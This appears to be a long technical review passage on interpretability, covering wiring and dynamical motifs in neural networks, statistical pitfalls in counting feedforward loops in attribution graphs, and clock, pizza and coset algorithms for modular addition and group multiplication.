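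The biological function does not carry over directly to a transformer. An attribution graph covers a single prediction, for which each layer runs once, so no signal lasts five minutes or twenty. The point about logic still applies, since a neuron's threshold can determine whether it computes OR or AND without any change in the wiring.

### Motifs in the weights of a small network

In *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Zambra, Testolin and Maritan looked for wiring motifs in a network's weights. Their network had 31 inputs, hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons, and four outputs. They trained it to sort artificial data into four classes, using one dataset with a tree-like hierarchy and another with four independent clusters. For each dataset they tried three standard ways of choosing the random starting weights.

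A feedforward loop cannot occur in a network whose neurons connect only to the next layer, because the loop's third neuron would have to be both one layer and two layers after its first. Zambra and colleagues therefore counted patterns of four and six neurons. Every neuron in their networks connected to all those in the next layer, so they treated weights near zero as absent and divided the rest into strongly positive, strongly negative and mild.

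Zambra and colleagues found that two four-neuron patterns stood out whatever the dataset or starting weights: the diamond, in which one neuron reaches another through two intermediate neurons, and a pattern they call bi-parallel. Milo and colleagues had earlier used "bi-parallel" for the diamond itself. Both patterns are also common in the networks that carry signals inside cells, and Zambra and colleagues suggest that neural networks and these signalling networks may process information in similar ways.

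Both patterns were already the most prominent before training. A stack of fully connected layers contains many diamond patterns, and Zambra and colleagues acknowledge that the layered design may by itself explain the result. They used a rule of thumb to choose the cut-off for treating a weight as missing. The six-neuron patterns differed between datasets, but the researchers could not rule out training noise as the cause.

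Zambra and colleagues also noticed that the network learned faster from the two starting schemes where these patterns were most prominent, and suggested that the patterns help. But researchers had already designed or adopted those schemes because they improve training, so the patterns may be a side effect. Zambra and colleagues propose a more convincing test, which is to start from weights in which the usual motifs are rare and check whether training brings them back.

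### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Feedforward loops are possible in transformers because the residual stream lets any layer influence any later one. Lindsey and colleagues pointed one out in their graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for saying a capital to activate features for saying "Austin". The Dallas features also have direct positive connections to the "Austin" features, so Dallas is X, Texas is Y and Austin is Z. The loop is coherent because both routes help activate the "Austin" features.

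Interventions in the original model support the longer route. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", although "Dallas" was still in the prompt. The route through the state therefore overrode the shortcut, at least at the intervention strength they used.

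None of these interventions isolates the shortcut. To do that, a researcher could inhibit the Dallas features while holding the Texas features at their normal level, and check whether "Austin" became less likely. Without such a test, the direct connection is a prediction from the graph, which describes a replacement model.

### Counting loops in 99 attribution graphs

A loop has to recur to count as a motif. In February 2026, Michael J. Kenney posted an analysis of 99 attribution graphs from Neuronpedia, a site that hosts interpretability tools and data. The graphs had 24 to 433 nodes and covered tasks such as arithmetic, code and factual recall. Kenney compared each graph with 1,000 random versions of it. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) later featured his tool, Circuit-Motifs, among Neuronpedia's community projects.

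| Pattern | Result | Mean Z |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward loop | Enriched in all 99 graphs | +25.7 |
| Chain (A→B→C, with no edge between A and C) | Enriched in 97 per cent | +19.8 |
| Five patterns with a two-way connection | Depleted in 99 to 100 per cent | −15 to −17 |
| Three-node cycle | Depleted in 98 per cent | Not given |

The analysis is preliminary. The online forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against writing that relies heavily on language models. The rejection is not evidence against the numbers, but there is a separate problem with them.

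Kenney writes that his random graphs allow edges only from earlier layers to later ones. Such a graph cannot contain a two-way connection or a cycle. The count of either pattern would be zero in the real graph and in every random one, so the standard deviation would also be zero and Z would be undefined. A Z of −15 is possible only if the random graphs contained many two-way connections. Either the description of the random graphs is wrong or the tool did something else.

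Forbidding cycles creates feedforward loops even without training, which matters for the main result. If three nodes are all connected and each edge points in a random direction, six of the eight possible arrangements are feedforward loops and two are cycles. If cycles are forbidden, every such trio is a feedforward loop. Allowing two-way connections reduces the number of feedforward loops further, because each uses two edges to join one pair of nodes and leaves fewer for joining others.

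A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. One of Kenney's graphs, for a question about bomb-making that the model refused to answer, has 69 nodes and 876 edges. Suppose the edges are random except that they all point forwards. A share $q = 876/2346 \approx 0.37$ of the pairs are connected, and the expected number of loops among the 52,394 possible trios is

$$52{,}394 \times q^3 \approx 2{,}730$$

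If the same number of edges can point either way, each possible edge exists with probability $p = q/2$, and the expected number is

$$52{,}394 \times 6\,p^3(1-p)^3 \approx 1{,}100$$

The first graph has about two and a half times as many loops as the second, although both are random. The gap should be smaller in Kenney's comparison, because his random graphs kept each node's number of incoming and outgoing edges, which preserves some of the forward direction. It is unknown how much of the mean Z of 25.7 would remain if the random graphs were acyclic. By the same calculation, chains are about 5 per cent rarer in the forward-only graph, so the enrichment of chains may need a different explanation.

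The post also describes pattern 021C, the chain, as one node that sends to two others, which is a fan-out. This may be a slip in wording, since elsewhere the post calls it a chain. More importantly, the count ignores whether connections are positive or negative, so it cannot show that the loops are coherent. In Kenney's own analysis of the Dallas prompt, one loop is incoherent because a feature for saying a capital promotes a later feature through an intermediate one but inhibits it directly.

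Stronger evidence is hard to find. *A Path Already Walked* (2026), a workshop paper, argues for borrowing such tools from neuroscience and says that random versions of a transformer graph should preserve its density, number of connections per node and layer order. It proposes testing whether motif profiles can group fine-tuned models by how they behave, but reports no experiments.

### How the choice of random graph changes the answer

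Other fields have met the same difficulty. In *Exploring the randomness of Directed Acyclic Networks*, Goñi, Corominas-Murtra and colleagues (2010) compared four ways of randomizing graphs without cycles. Their graphs included a family tree of cells and a network of PhD students and their advisers. They studied how a node's number of connections relates to its neighbours' numbers, rather than motifs. The real networks looked unusual compared with random versions that ignored the direction of the edges, but most of the difference disappeared when the random versions kept the direction.

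*Compression-based inference of network motif sets* tested the standard method for finding motifs on artificial random networks that should have contained none. The method found almost none when the comparison graphs came from the same random process as the network, but it found spurious motifs when they came from a different process. *Optimized Null Model for Protein Structure Networks* shows a similar problem in real data. Almost all of 29 patterns looked significantly common or rare when compared with random graphs that ignored the proteins' three-dimensional geometry, but only 5 to 11 did when the random graphs included it. Attribution graphs also have a structure that limits their connections, since information can't flow to an earlier layer or token position.

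Chen, Matejek and colleagues warn that a motif count in a dense graph can be high because many copies share the same nodes and edges. In the forward-only random graph with 69 nodes, each edge belongs to about nine loops on average, so a loop count in the thousands overstates the amount of separate evidence.

The choice of features also affects the count. If a larger dictionary splits each of the three features in a loop into two, and all the new features keep the old connections, one loop becomes $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ with no change in the model. The type of transcoder can change which motif scores highest. Kenney compared 21 prompts traced with two types. When each transcoder covered a single layer, the loop had the highest normalized score in all 21 graphs. With cross-layer transcoders, the chain had the highest score in 13.

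Pruning removes nodes and edges with little influence, and the result depends on how much a researcher removes. In Patel and colleagues' work, a strict setting left about 40 to 80 features per graph and a looser one left about 585. Removing a weak direct edge turns a feedforward loop into a chain. When Kenney varied the edge threshold on one graph, the cosine similarity between the resulting profiles ranged from 0.84 to 0.99, so the overall profile was fairly stable for that graph. That check doesn't test the choice of random graphs, which looks like the bigger problem.

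### Counting patterns among labelled groups

Counting wiring patterns among groups of related features, rather than single ones, would avoid some of the duplication. In the Dallas example, X, Y and Z are already groups, which Lindsey and colleagues assembled by hand. Software can now do much of the grouping. Patel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from examples of text that activate it, sort the 50 most influential features into named groups, assign the rest in batches, and then merge or drop groups.

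They compared the automatic groups with human groupings of 15 graphs from the small language model Gemma-2-2B. In one test, a language model saw a group's description and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. It succeeded 81 per cent of the time for automatic groups, which had about four features, and 67 per cent for human groups, which had about five. In a second test, which used passages of text instead of features, both kinds of group scored 82 per cent. These scores measure how well a description fits its group, not whether the group acts as a unit in the model.

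Patel and colleagues tested that separately on questions like the Dallas one. Suppressing the group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, made the right answer less likely, and doubling the group's activity made that answer more likely.

Other methods group features by how they behave. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) groups them by their activity on related prompts written by a language model. A tool called ADAG clusters neurons by their patterns of attribution. Clustering by attribution may suit motif analysis better than grouping by description, because two features can have similar descriptions but different connections.

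With labelled groups, a researcher could count a specific kind of loop instead of all the loops in a graph. Patel and colleagues' 100 questions all have the same structure, so one could check how often the place named in the question has a direct positive connection to the answer as well as a route through the state or country. Blocking each route separately would then show whether the direct connection matters.

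Grouping features complicates the comparison with chance, however, because it can create two-way connections between groups even though no individual feature influences an earlier layer. If one group contains features from layers 5 and 15 and another contains a feature from layer 10, each group can influence the other. Patel and colleagues' method could create such connections because it ignores layers when it forms groups. To make the random versions, researchers would have to randomize the graph of individual features and then apply the same grouping. Otherwise, the count would again partly reflect how they built the graph.

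## Patterns of activity in recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and uses the same connections, with the same weights, at every step. Any neuron may connect to any other. This makes it hard to tell what the network does from a wiring diagram, so researchers study how its activity changes over time. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) use "dynamical motif" to mean a recurring pattern of activity that carries out a specific computation. Some language models, such as Mamba, are also recurrent, but most of this research concerns small networks and tasks borrowed from neuroscience.

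### Fixed points, attractors and rotations

The activity of all $N$ neurons at step $t$ forms a vector $h_t$, the network's state. The network computes it from the previous state and the current input $x_t$:

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The state is a point that moves through a space of $N$ dimensions, and a few kinds of movement keep turning up.

| Pattern | What the state does | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
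| Stable fixed point | Stays where it is and returns after a small push | Remembering one of several options |
| Saddle point | Approaches from some directions and leaves in others | Choosing between options |
| Line attractor | Returns to a line but can rest anywhere along it | Remembering a quantity |
| Ring attractor | Does the same on a closed loop | Remembering an angle |
| Limit cycle | Settles into one loop and repeats it | Producing a rhythm |
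| Rotation | Turns through the space, without having to settle into a particular loop | Moving information into new directions |

To find fixed points, researchers hold the input at a constant value $x^*$ and search for states that the update barely changes, by minimising

$$q(h) = \frac{1}{N}\,\lVert h - F(h, x^*) \rVert^2$$

from many starting states. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) traces this approach to work by Sussillo and Barak in 2013. Near a fixed point $h^*$, the network is almost linear:

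$$h_t - h^* \approx J\,(h_{t-1} - h^*), \qquad J_{ij} = \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial h_j}$$

Each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $J$ describes how one step changes a small displacement along one direction. The displacement shrinks if $|\lambda| < 1$ and grows if $|\lambda| > 1$. A complex pair of eigenvalues makes the state rotate. A line attractor has one eigenvalue close to 1, for movement along the line, and eigenvalues of smaller magnitude for every other direction.

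### A memory in one neuron

One neuron that feeds back into itself is enough to store a bit. Suppose

$$h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$$

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Without input, the neuron has fixed points at 0 and at about ±0.96. The slope of the update at a fixed point is $2(1-h^2)$, which is 2 at zero and 0.17 at the other two. The neuron therefore moves away from zero, but near ±0.96 any small error shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step.

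If the neuron starts at −0.96, an input of 3 lasting one step raises it to 0.80. It then climbs without further input to 0.92, 0.95 and 0.96, where it stays. An input of 1 raises it only to −0.72, and it then returns to −0.96, so weak noise does not erase the memory.

To store a quantity, a neuron needs a different update, $h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + x_t$. If $\lambda$ is exactly 1, every value is a fixed point and the neuron keeps a running total of its inputs. If $\lambda$ is 0.99, 37 per cent of an input's effect remains after 100 steps. In general, the memory lasts about $1/|\ln|\lambda||$ steps.

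Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, found this kind of running total in networks trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones. In a network trained on Yelp reviews, about 500 approximate fixed points lay along a line. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state towards one end, "horrible" pushed it towards the other, and neutral words hardly moved it. The slowest direction kept information for roughly 1,000 tokens and the next two for roughly 100. By the end of an average review of about 175 words, the slowest direction would retain about 84 per cent of the first word's effect, and the next two about 17 per cent.

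The same mechanism appeared in four recurrent architectures and on three datasets. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), the attractors of a network that sorts text into $N$ classes typically form a simplex with $N-1$ dimensions, which is a triangle for three classes.

### Fifteen tasks in one network

Driscoll and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that learns many tasks reuses its motifs. They trained networks, mostly with 128 or 256 neurons, on 15 tasks used in research on humans and animals. In MemoryPro, the network receives an angle, waits after the angle disappears and then responds in the same direction, while in MemoryAnti it responds in the opposite direction. In other tasks, it compares two angles or chooses the stronger of two signals. A separate input indicates the current task.

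*Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* explains that fixed-point analysis is practical here because the inputs, apart from noise, stay constant within each period of a trial. Each period has its own set of fixed points. In MemoryPro, the state starts near a central fixed point and moves outwards in a direction that depends on the angle. During the wait, a ring attractor holds it in place. At first this ring lies in directions that don't affect the network's output. When the signal to respond arrives, the ring rotates into directions that do, and the network responds. *JEDI* (2026), a method that infers a network's dynamics from its activity, recovered a very similar set of fixed points for this task.

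To test whether two tasks share a motif, Driscoll and colleagues changed the input gradually from one task's to the other's,

$$u(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,u_1 + \alpha\,u_2$$

and searched for fixed points again each time $\alpha$ rose by 0.05. They counted the motif as shared if the relevant fixed point moved smoothly and kept its stability. By this test, several tasks that require remembering an angle used the same ring attractor, and two tasks that require remembering a category used the same pair of stable points. A task with a delayed opposite response and one with an immediate matching response shared nothing.

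The test can show sharing but can't rule it out, because another path between the two inputs might avoid the jump. Driscoll and colleagues had expected a shortage of neurons to explain the sharing, but it persisted in networks that were nearly ten times as large and trained without noise.

The researchers then grouped neurons by how much each one's activity varied with the stimulus in each period of each task, and silenced the groups. Silencing one group impaired performance only on tasks with a delayed response, because the ring no longer rotated into the output directions. Silencing another impaired performance on tasks that required an opposite response but barely affected MemoryPro. The boundaries between groups were partly arbitrary, and for two kinds of memory they silenced a pair of neighbouring groups together.

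Whether a motif has its own neurons also depends on the activation function. The groups of neurons were clear in networks whose activity could not be negative. Networks with tanh neurons organised the tasks similarly, but along directions that mixed many neurons, much as features in other networks often don't correspond to single neurons.

The learning experiments are better evidence that motifs work as reusable parts. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on two tasks, one with an opposite response and one with a memory period. They then froze all the weights except those from the input that signals a new task, MemoryAnti, which needs both abilities. These networks learned MemoryAnti about as quickly as networks that had already learned all 14 other tasks. Networks without earlier practice at opposite responses learned it slowly or not at all.

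### A motif has no fixed size

Driscoll and colleagues describe dynamical motifs as a level between the neuron and the network. This fits their groups of neurons, but the same motif can also be much smaller or larger. A single neuron can keep a running total, while the line attractor in a review classifier can involve every neuron in the layer. If the three scales are defined by architecture, the single neuron is a micro-circuit and the line attractor is a meso-circuit. In both cases, one number, the position along the line, describes the network's memory. The number of directions in which the state moves is therefore a better measure of a motif's complexity than the number of neurons.

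### What different architectures share

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) made a larger comparison in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, training 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. The networks covered four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes, four strengths of regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and 30 random starting points. One architecture was the plain recurrent network, and the other three had gates, which are learned switches that control how much of the old state the network keeps.

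| Task | Largely shared | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Remember the last sign, + or −, in each of three channels | Eight stable fixed points at the corners of a cube, with saddle points between them | Geometry of the activity |
| Produce a sine wave at a requested frequency | One fixed point inside each loop, with a slightly unstable rotation around it | Geometry, and small differences in the rotation's frequency |
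| Add up one of two noisy inputs and ignore the other | An approximate line attractor for each input | Geometry, and the number of directions that store the total |

For the first task, the researchers turned each network's fixed points into a graph, with edges representing the probability that the state would move from one point to another. These graphs were very similar across architectures. The researchers also compared the geometry of the networks' activity by measuring how well a linear transformation could align the activity of two networks. This geometry differed systematically between architectures and activation functions. On the third task, a trained network could even look more like an untrained one than like another trained network with a different activation function. Similarities and differences in activity are therefore only weak evidence about whether networks share a mechanism.

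A plain network stored the total of its inputs along a single direction, while gated networks spread it over many. The line attractors also varied somewhat with the activation function.

The graph comparison worked only for networks with the same number of fixed points, so on the first task Maheswaranathan and colleagues left out the networks with an unusual number. These made up less than 10 per cent of the total, but they were the most likely to have found a different solution, so excluding them may slightly overstate the agreement.

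### Solutions that training usually misses

A solution that thousands of networks share may be the only good one or just the easiest to learn. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) looked for others by penalising a new network if its activity could predict that of a standard network. The penalised networks solved three tasks, including MemoryPro, without the usual attractors. In the new MemoryPro solution, which had no ring of fixed points, the state kept rotating during the wait, and the direction that encoded the angle rotated with it.

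The alternatives were usually a little less accurate under the training conditions. But one beat the standard networks on MemoryPro when the noise was high and the wait was long, so it was a different solution rather than just a less accurate version of the ring.

A later analysis suggests why ordinary training favours attractors. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, studied a linear network that has to reproduce a number after a delay:

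$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + Wx + b\,u(t), \qquad y(t) = c^\top x(t)$$

Here $u$ is a brief input pulse, $W$ holds the recurrent weights and $y$ is the output. If the aim is to keep the weights small, the best solution for all but short delays stores the number along one direction in which activity barely fades, much like a line attractor. Training from small starting weights leads to a similar solution. If the aim is to keep total activity low, the best networks pass a weak signal through many directions and amplify it just before the output is due. So at least part of the agreement between trained networks comes from how people train them.

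Researchers often look for motifs by plotting only the few directions in which a network's activity varies most. Such a plot could miss the mechanism in the low-activity networks, because the directions with the most activity were not the ones that most affected the output.

*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that ordinary training can also produce several different internal structures, even with the same task and the same loss.

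### Short loops and what a network can compute

Talpir and Schneidman (2026), in *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, return to wiring patterns but study what each pattern lets a network compute rather than how often it occurs. They trained all 64 possible wirings of three neurons on all 256 yes-or-no functions of their inputs, and all 4,096 wirings of four neurons on all 65,536 such functions. The input set the neurons' starting activity, and the network had to give its answer three steps later.

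Most wirings could learn only a few functions. Those with short cycles, or loops of two or three neurons, did much better. In four-neuron networks, the number of connections and of two- and three-neuron cycles predicted most of the variation in how many functions a network could learn. In samples of larger networks with ten inputs, random wirings with cycles also outperformed several kinds without them, and adding three-neuron cycles to sparse networks helped further.

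The set-up gives cycles part of this advantage. No neuron can connect to itself and the input appears only once, so after three steps the only information left is what has travelled along three connections in a row. Three neurons without a cycle have no such path, so their output can't depend on the input. Four neurons without a cycle have at most one such path, so their output can depend on only one input. Talpir and Schneidman suggest that cycles provide short-term memory, which fits this reasoning. Short cycles might matter less if neurons could connect to themselves or if the input stayed on.

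### Coupled motifs in models of brain circuits

*Algebraic Emergence of Effective Theories in Canonical Recurrent Motifs* (Dehghani, 2026) examines how two motifs interact, using simplified models of brain circuits rather than trained networks. The first motif, divisive normalization, divides a neuron's response by the pooled activity of its neighbours. In the second, winner-take-all, two groups of neurons compete through shared inhibition until one wins. Dehghani reduced the first to four possible states and the second to eight, then listed every change of state that any sequence of inputs could produce.

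The winner-take-all circuit settles at a fixed point under any constant input. Repeating a certain pair of inputs makes it alternate between two states that have the same winner, one with inhibition off and the other with inhibition on. The circuit can then distinguish an odd number of repetitions from an even number, which it cannot do under constant input.

When the winner also controlled the normalization, Dehghani found a cycle in which the inhibition and the strength of normalization changed together. This joint cycle did not exist when the two circuits ran without interacting. It appeared in 65,278 of the 65,536 possible ways for the winner to control normalization, so it did not depend on one carefully chosen connection. Coupling the circuits in the other direction produced a cycle of four joint states, while each motif analyzed alone had shown only two-state cycles. The four-state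 cycle is the clearer gain in ability, because two-state cycles were already possible without coupling.

These gains can disappear depending on when the circuits update. When the two circuits controlled each other and took turns updating, the coupling that Dehghani considered biologically plausible produced no cycles.

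## When two circuits count as the same: the case of modular addition

The recurrent networks that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained on one task agreed in their fixed points and disagreed in the geometry of their activity. Every classification of circuits meets this problem, because putting two circuits in one class means counting them as the same in some respect. There are at least four criteria to choose from, and each is looser than the one before:

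1. **Same weights up to relabelling.** Swapping two neurons in a layer along with all their connections changes nothing. With ReLU, one can also double a neuron's incoming weights and threshold and halve its outgoing weights. Two networks match if changes like these turn one into the other.
2. **Same intermediate quantities.** Both networks compute the same numbers on the way to the answer, perhaps spread over different neurons.
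3. **Same algorithm.** Both follow the same steps, perhaps with different numbers in them.
4. **Same behaviour.** Both give the same output for every input. A table of memorised answers would pass this test too.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes strong from weak universality, and the dividing line falls roughly between the second and third criteria. Strong universality requires models trained in similar ways to form the same features and circuits, while weak universality requires only shared principles.

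Addition modulo a prime is a convenient test case because researchers can check a network on every input. The network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$ and must output the remainder of $a+b$ after division by $p$. With $p = 7$, the numbers work like days of the week, so 5 + 4 gives 2. Most experiments use larger primes, such as 59 or 113.

### The clock

Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out one solution in 2023. The network places every number on a circle, with $a$ at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$. The whole number $k$ is the frequency. With $k = 1$, consecutive numbers are neighbours on the circle, and with $k = 2$ each step skips a place. The network then adds the two angles with the usual identities:

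$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

Finally, it compares the result with the angle of each candidate answer $c$:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc = \cos w(a+b-c)$$

This logit is largest when $c$ is the right answer. The hard part is multiplying $\cos wa$ by $\cos wb$, since a ReLU neuron only adds up its inputs before applying a threshold. An attention head can help, because it multiplies values by attention weights that depend on the input.

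### The pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a second solution that needs no multiplication. The network averages the two points, which gives a midpoint inside the circle:

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

Here $E_a = (\cos wa, \sin wa)$. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and these lines divide the disc into slices, hence the name. The midpoint's direction gives only half the angle the network needs, and the factor in front can be negative, which moves the point to the opposite side of the centre. Absolute values solve both problems, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$ (the two never differ by more than 0.17). If the midpoint has coordinates $(x, y)$, then

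$$|x| - |y| \approx \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b)$$

The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the sine. Two ReLU neurons are enough for each absolute value, as in the simplified dog-head circuit. Comparing the result with each candidate, as in the clock, gives

$$Q_{\text{pizza}} \approx \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

For 1 + 5 with $p = 7$ and $k = 1$, one step on the circle is about 51 degrees, and the extra factor is $|\cos 103°| \approx 0.22$.

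| Candidate $c$ | Clock logit | Pizza logit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (correct) | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| 5 or 0 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| 4 or 1 | −0.22 | −0.05 |
| 3 or 2 | −0.90 | −0.20 |

Both methods give 6, but the pizza's lead over the runner-up is 0.08, compared with 0.38 for the other method. The numbers 1 and 5 are nearly opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is near the centre, where all the slices meet. For 3 + 3, which has the same answer, the factor is 1 and the two methods have the same lead.

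Adding a second circle, with $k = 2$, mostly fixes this. Its factor for 1 and 5 is 0.90, and adding the logits from both circles gives the correct answer, 6, a lead of 0.76. Trained networks also rely on having more than one circle. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right, compared with 91.4 per cent when they kept three. With one circle, its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between $a$ and $b$, as the formula predicts.

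### What decides between them

To find out when each solution appears, Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers in which they could turn attention down gradually. They replaced each attention matrix $M$ with

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha) J$$

where $J$ is a matrix of ones. At $\alpha = 1$ attention works normally, and at $\alpha = 0$ it treats every position alike. They then classified the trained networks with two measures.

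Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine similarity between the gradients of a logit with respect to $E_a$ and $E_b$. A pizza depends only on $E_a + E_b$, so the two gradients are equal and the score is 1. In a clock, the effect of changing one input depends on the other, so the gradients generally differ. Distance irrelevance is the average spread of the correct answers' logits among input pairs with the same $a-b$, divided by their spread over all pairs. It is low for a pizza because $a-b$ explains much of the variation in those logits. A typical network with constant attention scored 0.99 on gradient symmetricity and 0.17 on distance irrelevance, while one with normal attention scored 0.33 and 0.85.

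Networks with strong attention tended to learn the clock and those with weak attention the pizza, with a fairly sharp switch between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the ordinary layers more capable but helps attention less, because an attention weight is a single number at any width. Some networks near the boundary may use a clock on some circles and a pizza on others.

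The two solutions are far from a complete list. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that learned the task counted as circular, as did between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The rest arranged their numbers in lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left these arrangements for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) still describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. The disagreement may come partly from the requirement that a network score at least 99.5 per cent on a measure of circularity to count as circular.

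### Representations or cosets

The integers modulo $p$ form a group under addition. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements, an element that changes nothing, and a way to undo each element. Another example is $S_5$, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups and proposed one algorithm for all of them. A representation $\rho$ gives every element a matrix, in such a way that multiplying matrices matches combining elements: $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. The network looks up the matrices for $a$ and $b$, multiplies them, and scores each candidate $c$ by

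$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

The trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, is largest when $c = ab$. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos w(a+b-c)$, so the clock is a special case.

A group has several basic representations. Over 50 runs on $S_5$ that differed only in their random seed, networks learned different representations and different numbers of them, most often two. They were not reliably biased toward the representations with the smallest matrices. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the evidence supported weak universality and counted against strong universality.

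Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and found no matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case with one-by-one matrices. They found neurons that test simple facts about a rearrangement. One might test whether the combined rearrangement moves the object in place 5 to place 1. The rearrangement applied first moves that object to some place $i$. The one applied second fills place 1 with the object from some place $j$. The test succeeds exactly when $i = j$, and the neuron computes

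$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big((2i-6) + (6-2j)\big) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(2(i-j)\big)$$

The neuron is active only if $i > j$, so activity rules out the move. If it is inactive, either the test has succeeded or $i < j$, and a second neuron with the signs reversed distinguishes these two cases. The 25 combinations of a starting place and a final place together identify any rearrangement. All rearrangements with the same $i$ form a coset, one of the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides a group.

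Stander and colleagues searched for such blocks in 228 networks trained on rearrangements of five or six objects. For over 99 per cent of the neurons, they found a subgroup whose cosets helped explain the neuron's inputs, which were usually almost constant within each coset. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which should help if zero means "match" and any other number means "no match". In the $S_5$ networks, the average loss fell from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4 \times 10^{-13}$, an improvement that the account based on representations gives no reason to expect.

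That evidence is weaker than it looks. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the interventions on a network to which the coset account could not apply and got results in the same direction. They also showed how both earlier teams could have described the same neurons correctly. The most commonly learned large representation of $S_5$ uses four-by-four matrices that shuffle five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. A neuron that tracks one of these points takes its input from the representation, and that input is also constant on cosets.

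Unlike the others, this combined account explains why networks learn one representation of $S_5$ much more often than another, even though both use four-by-four matrices. The smallest set of points for the more common representation has five members, so a complete circuit needs $5^2 = 25$ neurons, while the other representation needs ten points and 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning each into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network in less time than running the network on every input. The program based on their own account guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of 100 networks trained on $S_5$. The one based on the coset account gave no guarantee for any of them, though they concede that their translation of it may have been too pessimistic. For about half the networks, even the program based on the combined account gave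 no guarantee, and many of these networks lacked some of the structure that account requires. So networks with the same architecture, trained on the same task, can differ in whether they fit the best available explanation.

### One algorithm at a more abstract level

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks, pizzas and coset circuits are all versions of one method. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a problem into smaller ones. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 after division by 7 and remainder 10 after division by 13, it must be 10. All numbers with the same remainder after division by 7 form a coset, as do those with the same remainder after division by 13, and the answer is the one number below 91 in both cosets.

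A prime has no factors to split by, so the researchers loosened the definition. For a neuron with frequency $f$ and a prime modulus $n$, let $d$ be the step for which $fd$ leaves remainder 1. An approximate coset is then a run of numbers in steps of $d$:

$$\{c - k_1 d,\ \dots,\ c - d,\ c,\ c + d,\ \dots,\ c + k_2 d\}$$

With $n = 7$ and $f = 2$, the step is 4, and the wave $\cos(2\pi \cdot 2x/7)$ is positive on 3, 0 and 4, which are consecutive in steps of 4. In the abstract algorithm, the network uses a few random frequencies, and their number grows roughly in proportion to $\log n$. For each frequency, it forms neurons that respond to different approximate cosets containing the answer. The right answer is the number that gets the most support overall.

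McCracken and colleagues tested this on ordinary networks and transformers with one to four layers. Three results stand out:

- They replaced first-layer neurons with the sum of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$, and accuracy stayed at 100 per cent across a wide range of training settings. Later layers of transformers also needed waves in $a+b$.
- The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.
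- When the modulus was 66, which is $2 \times 3 \times 11$, networks favoured frequencies that divide it and so produce exact cosets.

The theory behind the second result gives actual numbers. It says that $m$ random frequencies are enough, with probability at least $\rho$, for the right logit to lead every other by more than $\delta m$ if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

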